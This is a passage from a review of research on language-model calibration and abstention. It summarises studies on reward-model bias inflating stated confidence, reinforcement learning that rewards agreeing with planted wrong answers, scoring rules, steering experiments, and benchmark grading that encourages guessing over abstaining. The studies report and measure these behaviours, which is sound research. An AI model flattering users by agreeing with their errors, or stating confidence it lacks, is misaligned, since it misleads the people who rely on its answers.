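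Leng and colleagues tested whether this bias reaches the policy. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so there were none for the reward model to score. In another version, they added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. After this training, Llama's calibration error was higher than the starting model's in nine of 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with step-by-step reasoning, it was 0.19 before training, 0.18 after ordinary PPO and 0.27 when the training prompts asked for confidence. This is fairly direct evidence that a biased reward model can inflate stated confidence, although it comes from small models. Correcting the reward model's bias lowered the error, and later work has made calibration part of the reward.

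### Training a model to agree with mistakes

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Raters may reward it, as they reward confident wording, because it is pleasant to read. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy also damages calibration.

Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The first had no further training, the second was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and the third went through 750 steps of reinforcement learning on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The third version earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Sahoo then gave all three versions 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence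 from the probabilities they assigned to the four answer letters.

| Version | Calibration error | Worst gap in any bin | Accuracy | Calibration error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree with errors | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse described in the paper's title. Sahoo also fitted a correction to each version's probabilities on 200 separate questions. He notes that after this correction, the sycophantic version still had a larger error than the one trained on correct answers. But its error was smaller than the original model's, which does not suggest that sycophancy did lasting damage.

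The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the original model's calibration error, 0.075 to 0.126, is wide compared with the difference of 0.006. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that its earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. The reward also encouraged words of certainty, while the test measured letter probabilities, so the model could have learned to sound more certain without changing those probabilities.

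### A score based on decisions

Calibration error weights a gap between confidence and accuracy only by its size and the number of answers affected. But for someone who acts on the model's confidence, a gap near 100% confidence can do much more harm than the same gap near 50%. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how well a user would do by following the model's stated confidence. The user applies the earlier rule for answering or abstaining, and accepts an answer if the stated confidence s is at least the confidence threshold t. This threshold corresponds to an error penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

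The score averages the user's payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. The user accepts the answer at every threshold up to s, so a right answer contributes s. A wrong answer contributes

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer therefore scores −0.19 if the model stated 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. The user breaks even on answers given with 99% confidence if about 79% of them are right. Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0, so a negative score means the user would have done better, averaged over the thresholds, by rejecting every answer.

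Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical multiple-choice questions (MedQA), and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The table ranks the models by their SimpleQA score.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA score | MedQA score | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 52.7% | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
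| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | −0.63 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5% | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.8% | −0.86 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 60.1% | −0.90 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 64.2% | −1.09 | 0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 | 0.57 | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 70.5% | −1.30 | 0.70 | −5.06 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 | 0.47 | −1.68 |
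| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | −3.63 | 0.39 | −6.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 84.2% | −3.86 | 0.48 | −5.01 |

Every model had a positive score on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. The models answered at least 75% of the medical questions correctly, so high confidence was usually justified there. They kept much of that confidence on SimpleQA's factual questions, which they mostly got wrong. More accurate models tended to score higher, but Grok-3 had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA and ranked only fifth. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and calibration error, yet Llama's score was much lower because it was close to 100% confident in more of its wrong answers.

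How a user asks for confidence also affects a model's score. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues asked five of the models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then took the one with the highest probability. This raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, with little change in accuracy. All five models scored best with this method, but their scores were still negative.

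The score has no lower limit, so a few answers can dominate it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.62 at 99% confidence and 8.21 at 99.99%, though few users would treat those two confidence levels differently. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies the score to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Verbal confidence and confidence from repeated samples both scored far below zero, because both methods gave near-certain estimates for some runs that failed. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models but not GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, so their ranking omits several of the most widely used systems.

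### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran's study suggests one reason verbal confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. Without mentioning abstention, he first asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. He then showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". This let him compare how well the stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would choose to give it.

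He measured both using AUROC. For correctness, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while verbal confidence on the labelled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. On one dataset, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, stated 100% confidence more than 98% of the time. In reasoning models, verbal confidence did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons.

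These results are consistent with the finding by Tian and colleagues that verbal confidence was better calibrated. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, so a model's token probabilities can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated because they are all too high.

Verbal confidence predicted the models' later decisions better than it predicted whether their answers were right. Across all the tests, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for decisions than for correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct.

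Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness without containing a separate component linked to commitment. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 70%, its confidence will predict abstention perfectly, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention in the non-reasoning models, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness. Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate component. But a noisy estimate of correctness could produce much the same pattern if the same noise affected both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain.

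Probes of Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Kumaran recorded the model's activations just after it answered, before it was told it could abstain. A probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. A confident statement from such a model is therefore better evidence that it will keep its answer than that the answer is true.

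### Changing confidence inside the network

Confidence and abstention may correlate because both depend on something else, such as the topic of the question. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a causal link using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's activations while it runs. Their model, Gemma 3 27B, had to choose one of four answers to a factual question or abstain by choosing a fifth option.

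To find the steering pattern, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and calculated the probability of its best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. They averaged the model's activations separately for 25 questions where this margin was large and 25 where it was small, then subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin average to get the pattern. Adding the pattern to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

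The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if it had started answering questions it was less sure of.

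The experiment shows that something in the network controls abstention, but leaves some doubt about whether it is confidence. The researchers built the pattern from margins that include the probability of abstaining, so it may represent a general willingness to answer. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from abstention to the answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But the model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so the measured shift is almost the same thing as the decision it is meant to explain.

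Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 31B partly avoids this problem. He built the steering pattern by comparing the model's activations for answers with high and low verbal confidence, taken after it had answered but before he mentioned abstention. He then removed the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence still made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Verbal confidence is therefore connected to a state that influences what the model does. But the activations tracked the coming decision much better than they tracked correctness, so that state may be a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

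Kumaran and colleagues also told models, without altering their activations, to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. All four models abstained more as the percentage rose, but most did not apply it literally. When GPT-4o's calibrated token probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. At a threshold of 75%, the researchers' fitted formula predicts that GPT-4o would need a token probability of about 96% to be as likely to answer as to abstain. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the first version of the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the highest threshold. Gemma's result therefore shows how it responds to favourable wording.

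### Good ranking with the wrong level

A threshold rule compares a model's confidence with a fixed number, so a model can rank its answers correctly and still answer questions it should skip. Suppose a model gets 60% of one half of the questions right and 90% of the other half, but states 95% confidence on the first half and 99% on the second. The ranking is correct, but with a penalty of 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers everything and averages 0 points per question. If it stated 60% and 90% instead, the ranking would be the same, but it would answer only the second half and average 0.30 points across all questions.

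Wu and colleagues adjusted real models' stated confidence with isotonic regression, which estimates from separate questions how often answers at each confidence level are right and replaces the stated number with that rate. This never reverses how two answers rank by confidence. Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to 0.02, and its calibration error fell from 68% to 1.5%.

The new score is also about what Llama would get by stating 19% confidence, its average accuracy, on every question. The correction stopped the heavy losses from overconfidence, but the model still could not identify many answers worth accepting. If Llama had identified exactly which of its answers were right, it would have scored 0.19.

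A correction of this kind works only on questions like those used to fit it. Llama's calibration error was 68% on SimpleQA and 3.6% on MedQA, so its high confidence was a much better guide to accuracy on MedQA. If the correction were fitted to SimpleQA and applied to MedQA, a user with a penalty of 1 would probably reject most of Llama's answers, although 84% of its MedQA answers were right.

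## Whether models abstain more when errors cost more

A model can respond to a penalty even if its confidence is badly calibrated. When a wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 1, the model should skip more questions, although it may skip some it would have got right. Researchers can measure this response by asking a model the same questions several times and changing only the stated penalty. In two such studies, models hardly responded. In a third, most responded weakly, and in a fourth, they responded clearly but still answered too often.

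### How RiskEval works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and the reply "ABSTAIN" earned 0. They also asked each model for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They raised λ in steps to 100 and kept the rest of the wording the same.

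Wang and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including several small ones such as GPT-5-mini. They used 128 questions from GSM8K, the school maths set, and 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from dozens of fields. They also used all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

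The optimal rule is again to answer only above the confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ), which Wang and colleagues did not tell the models. They used it afterwards to calculate two measures:

- Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the optimal rule when the model's stated confidence is taken as its true chance of being right.
- Normalised regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the decision breaks the rule, and zero when it follows the rule.

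With a penalty of 10, for example, the threshold is 0.91. A model whose reported confidence is 67% breaks the rule if it answers anyway, with a regret of 0.24.

Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right. A model that states 99% confidence every time and always answers has perfect consistency and no regret at a penalty of 10, even if all its answers are wrong. The points a model earns are therefore a better guide to its performance. Wang and colleagues divided the average points per question by 1 + λ to get a normalised utility, which makes results at different penalties easier to compare. Always abstaining gives a utility of 0. At a penalty of 10, a utility of −0.5 means an average loss of 5.5 points per question.

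### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

Wang and colleagues report that abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Stated confidence also stayed flat, which is appropriate because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The table gives averages for Humanity's Last Exam over all penalties of 10 or more. The last column gives the utility each model would have had if the researchers had applied the optimal rule to its stated confidence.

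| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Utility | Utility with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
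| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.741 | 0.181 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.786 | 0.274 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 0.846 | 0.373 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, far below the lowest threshold in this range. Applying the rule would have cut its loss by 84%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency but the worst utility with the rule. It was often so confident that it would answer with or without the rule, and many of those answers were wrong. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret, 0.025, for the same reason.

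Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and fell abruptly from 10 upwards, which Wang and colleagues describe as a transition into unstable behaviour. But a model that never changed its behaviour would produce the same pattern. A model that is 67% confident should keep answering until the penalty exceeds about 2, and one that is 91% confident should keep answering until it exceeds about 10. GPT-4.1-mini's average confidence was 91%, so given that confidence, it was right to keep answering most questions until the penalty reached about 10. If it kept answering them at higher penalties, its consistency would fall abruptly.

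A model can abstain on a fair number of questions and still do so about equally often at every penalty, as GPT-5-mini probably did here. A model that answers every question has a utility equal to its accuracy minus the threshold, so without abstaining, GPT-5-mini would have needed an accuracy of at least 37% to reach −0.537. Its stated confidence and calibration error suggest a much lower accuracy.

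### Whether the models' confidence was good enough to use

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have information about their own uncertainty but don't use it well when deciding whether to abstain. The results on Humanity's Last Exam give this reading little support. Calibration errors ran from 0.47 to 0.85, and every model scored below zero, worse than always abstaining, even with the optimal rule applied to its confidence.

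The improvement from the rule doesn't show that the confidence figures were informative either. When answers lose points on average, a model loses less by answering fewer questions, whichever ones it skips. If GPT-5-mini had withheld 84% of its answers at random, it would have cut its expected loss by as much as the rule did.

A measure of how well confidence ranks a model's answers gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy after dropping the least confident answers, then averaged it over every share they could drop. If confidence carries no information, this average equals plain accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.53, while its plain accuracy was about 0.39 if it was overconfident at every level. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.05, with a plain accuracy of about 0.07 under the same assumption. Gemini's confidence so helped separate right answers from wrong ones, while GPT-4.1-mini's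 apparently did not.

Results on GPQA fit the researchers' conclusion better, because several models were reasonably well calibrated there. At penalties of 10 or more, answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 68%, with a calibration error of only 0.089, so it should have abstained on almost every question. Its policy consistency was 0.005, meaning it answered nearly all of them. Its utility was −0.274, and following the rule would have raised this to zero. GPT-5-nano could have avoided this loss even without telling its good answers from its bad ones, because its average confidence was well below the threshold.

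Earning points at these penalties is much harder than avoiding losses. With the rule applied, only Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a utility above zero on GPQA, and none exceeded 0.007. These gains look small partly because utility is normalised, so even a perfect score at a penalty of 10 gives only 0.09.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the probability its decision depends on. GPT-5-nano might state 68% while some internal estimate is close to 100%. It would lose the same points if its internal estimate were accurate but it ignored the penalty. A model with an inflated estimate needs better calibration, while one with an accurate estimate needs to learn to compare it with the penalty. RiskEval can't distinguish between these problems because it measures only what the model writes.

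A developer could bypass the model's decision and apply the rule in separate software, but the result depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81%, although about 97% of its answers were right. Applying the rule lowered its average utility over all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425, because nearly all the answers the rule discarded were correct.

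### A sweep of 11 models

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had earlier found much the same result with 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical questions. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, and a control with no penalty. They told the models that abstaining was allowed and asked them to maximise their expected score, a goal that the basic RiskEval prompt leaves implicit.

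The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5, so it still scores higher by answering every question than by abstaining on all of them. At a penalty of 25 it loses an average of 1.6 points per question, and at 100 it loses 9.1.

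Models trained to reason at length had no advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were among those that kept answering, and accuracy sometimes fell as the penalty rose. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training with verifiable rewards, in which a guess never scores less than an abstention. They conclude that a prompt can't override this training, and go on to train models with a penalty in the reward. Their explanation would account for models not abstaining more as the penalty rises, but so would raters' preference for confident answers. They also note that models trained with verifiable rewards abstain less well than their base versions, which is better evidence for their explanation.

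### The same models in an exam and a lottery

*Honesty over Accuracy* and RiskEval varied only the penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, also varied the reward for a right answer. The researchers tested three models from 2024 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and told them to score as high as possible. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold for answering is 20%. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the model should always answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the threshold is 89%.

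The researchers also offered the models a lottery with the same payoffs. One of four identical boxes contained a prize, and the model could open a box or decline. The researchers worded this prompt 100 ways without changing its meaning. The table shows how often each model refused to answer or to open a box.

| Points for right / wrong | GPT-4o, exam | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exam | Gemini 1.5 Pro, exam | GPT-4o, lottery | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lottery | Gemini 1.5 Pro, lottery |
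|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 / −8 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 / −4 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 / −1 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 8 / −1 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 / 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the exam, refusals rose with the penalty, clearly for Claude and barely for the other two models. All three answered most questions even under the payoffs in the top row, where answering could only lose points. They were not simply answering whenever they could, though, because they also refused up to 6% of questions under the payoffs in the bottom three rows, where any guess has a positive expected gain. In the lottery, the same models came close to the optimal policy.

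The researchers read 100 of the models' written explanations from each task. The models compared expected values in only 4 of the exam explanations, but in 95 of the lottery ones. In one exam explanation, a model put its confidence at 95% but wrote that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a possible gain of 1, even though answering had an expected gain of 0.55 points at that confidence.

The models could evidently do the arithmetic. But the lottery prompt makes the chance of winning obvious, so a good result there doesn't show that a model can estimate its own chance of being right and then act on that estimate. To test the whole process, the researchers split it into three prompts. The model first answered the question without seeing the payoffs, then stated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer. The next table gives results for payoffs of 1 and −8, on a scale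 where 1 means every answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Six models, one prompt | Six models, three prompts | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.36 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| MedQA | −0.57 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| GPQA | −3.47 | −1.31 | −3.21 | −0.05 |

GPT-4o's results on MMLU are better evidence of unused knowledge than any of RiskEval's results on Humanity's Last Exam. With three prompts, it scored 0.33, which beats always abstaining, so more than eight in nine of the answers it submitted were right. It must therefore have had some ability to tell which answers to keep, and it used that ability less with a single prompt. Listing the three steps in a single prompt did not reliably help. On GPQA, all six models scored below zero even with three prompts.

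### A clearer response on SimpleQA

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of them from OpenAI, reported a clearer response in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The article names GPT-5, but the guide to the study's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2, so the exact version is uncertain.

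The researchers offered credit for abstaining instead of announcing a penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each payoff and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the best policy is the same as for a penalty of 3. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

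Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. They also asked the questions with no scoring rule in the prompt and scored the answers as if errors had carried a penalty. The table compares these scores, at a penalty of 1, with the scores when the prompt included the rule. The last column shows the scores with an added consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

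| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Score, no rule | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated and consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

At a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Without a stated rule, Gemini therefore got 71% right and about 28% wrong, and hardly abstained. Claude got 37% right and about 30% wrong, and abstained on about a third of the questions. Stating the rule helped Grok most, raising its score by 0.20. Skipping a question it would have got wrong avoids a 1-point penalty, so if the rule only made Grok skip questions, it must have skipped at least another 20% of all questions.

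The models still abstained too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the submitted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The consistency check raised every model's score at these penalties too. Agreement between two answers therefore helps indicate whether they are right, and the models did not fully use this information when they answered once.

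The researchers also ran GPT-5-mini, one of the models in RiskEval. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it gave no answer to 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When the prompt gave credit only for correct answers and told it to guess if unsure, that share fell to 1.5%. Accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been skipping questions it would have got wrong. Its abstention rate can therefore change substantially, though here it was told to guess and had no penalty to weigh.

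### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in wording, questions and models all at once, so comparing them can rule out some explanations but can't confirm any.

| Study | Questions | What the prompt contained | Change in abstention as errors cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, GSM8K | Penalty, with a request for the best answer and a confidence | Almost none |
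| Mohamadi and colleagues | GSM8K, MedQA, GPQA | Penalty, with a request to maximise the expected score | Almost none |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | GPQA | All payoffs, with a request to score as high as possible | Small for two models, larger for one |
| Kalai and colleagues | SimpleQA | Credit for abstaining | An increase in all cases but one |

The prompts differ in whether they describe a loss for errors or a credit for abstaining. This probably matters little, because Kalai and colleagues also ran a small test with penalties and got similar results. A hint about the confidence threshold could matter more. Kalai and colleagues' example of a stated rule ends by telling the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct, so the model doesn't have to work out the threshold. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also abstained more when the instructions named a confidence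 threshold. Wang and colleagues deliberately left the threshold out. None of the four studies reports comparing the same prompt with and without such a hint.

RiskEval's request for the model's "best answer" may also have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, which changed almost nothing. But they kept the original request in the prompt, so the model received conflicting instructions. Removing the request would be a simple way to test whether it affected the results.

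The type of question could matter because SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, while GPQA and GSM8K require reasoning. A model that has worked through a problem has an argument for its answer and may treat that answer as certain. The lottery experiment shows that the task can change how much a model responds to the same payoffs. But unlike SimpleQA, the lottery doesn't require a model to judge its own knowledge. None of the four studies used the same prompt for both SimpleQA and a reasoning test, so this explanation is untested.

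Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. On GSM8K, most models were right so often that they had little reason to abstain unless the penalty was high. But models got far more questions wrong on Humanity's Last Exam than on SimpleQA, which gave them more reason to abstain, and their abstention rates hardly changed.

The kind of model may also matter. Kalai and colleagues tested their main prompts on developers' flagship models, while many of the models in RiskEval were smaller. Size can't fully explain the difference, because the 11-model sweep included Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a flagship model. GPT-5-mini hardly responded to RiskEval's penalties but changed drastically when told to guess on SimpleQA. Running the four flagship models through RiskEval would help separate the model's effect from the prompt's. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer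 ones may behave differently.

Sample size may explain a small part of the difference. An abstention rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points with 128 questions, compared with 0.5 with 4,326. So RiskEval could miss a shift of a few points on two of its question sets, but not one as large as Grok's on SimpleQA.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, where a model can learn regular patterns such as spelling but can't infer arbitrary facts it has rarely or never seen. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

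Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but most benchmarks discourage this by scoring an abstention the same as an error, as the simplest verifiable rewards also do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Guessing gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

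"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains some errors.

OpenAI uses the SimpleQA results of two of its own models to illustrate the effect of grading on accuracy. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages.

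| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.56 |

o4-mini is 2 points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank o4-mini higher, even though any penalty above about 0.04 per error puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

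Without a scoring rule in the prompt, the consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend that existing benchmarks state their scoring rule in each question. When they did this, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, they used the check to choose the better of the two answers instead of to abstain.

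The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest accuracy score, but not how much developers have shaped their models by pursuing such scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark results guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure that influence. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy on a single benchmark does not always determine which models are released.

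Accuracy grading is also a better explanation of why models guess in general than of how they respond to a stated penalty. A model shaped only by tests without penalties would have had no reason to learn to account for one, which fits the flat results in RiskEval. But the four flagship models abstained more on SimpleQA as the threshold rose, so some other part of their training, perhaps practice in following instructions, must have taught them to do so.

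## Whether models shift numerical answers away from the costlier error

When a model has to choose a number, researchers can measure which way a penalty moved its answer and how far it moved compared with the best response. They learn less when the model can only answer or abstain, because they see only whether the penalty made it switch. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on ordering stock, because these problems have known solutions and researchers have already tested people on them.

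### The newsvendor problem

In the newsvendor problem, described earlier, a shop orders stock before it knows the demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a version of this problem. The product sold for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any value from 1 to 300. In the high-margin condition, each unit cost 3 francs, so a missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and a leftover unit lost 3. In the low-margin condition, each unit cost 9 francs, which reversed the two losses.

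Under the quantile rule, the best order covers demand with probability 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 in the high-margin condition and 0.25 in the low-margin one. These orders are about 225 and 75 units, a shift of 150. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit and to weigh ordering too much against ordering too little, but it did not mention the rule. After each of the 15 rounds, the models received the actual demand and their profit.

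The table gives the average orders. The human figures come from an experiment that Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon published in 2000. The last two columns show the calculated expected profit per round from always ordering the average amount.

| | Low-margin order | High-margin order | Share of the required shift | Low-margin profit | High-margin profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 75 | 225 | 100% | 114 | 1,017 |
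| People | 134.06 | 176.83 | 29% | 45 | 970 |
| GPT-4 | 175.25 | 182.42 | 5% | −85 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 168.89 | 176.03 | 5% | −60 | 968 |
| LLaMA-8B | 158.45 | 147.72 | −7% | −24 | 896 |

People made less than a third of the required shift, far less than in the pointing experiments. The models barely shifted at all, and LLaMA-8B shifted slightly in the wrong direction. This had little effect on profit in the high-margin condition, where even LLaMA-8B's order earns 88% of the maximum. In the low-margin condition, all three models ordered more than about 150, the level above which orders lose money on average.

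Part of the problem was that the models carried their orders over from one condition to the next. Liu and colleagues' adjustment scores imply that GPT-4o ordered about 158 units in the low-margin condition when that condition came first, and about 179 when it followed the high-margin one. If we compare only the conditions that came first, GPT-4o's shift rises to about 22 units, or 15% of the required shift, but GPT-4's is still only about 6%. Despite feedback, GPT-4's orders also moved slightly further from the best order from round to round in both conditions.

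### Whether GPT-4o was near-optimal

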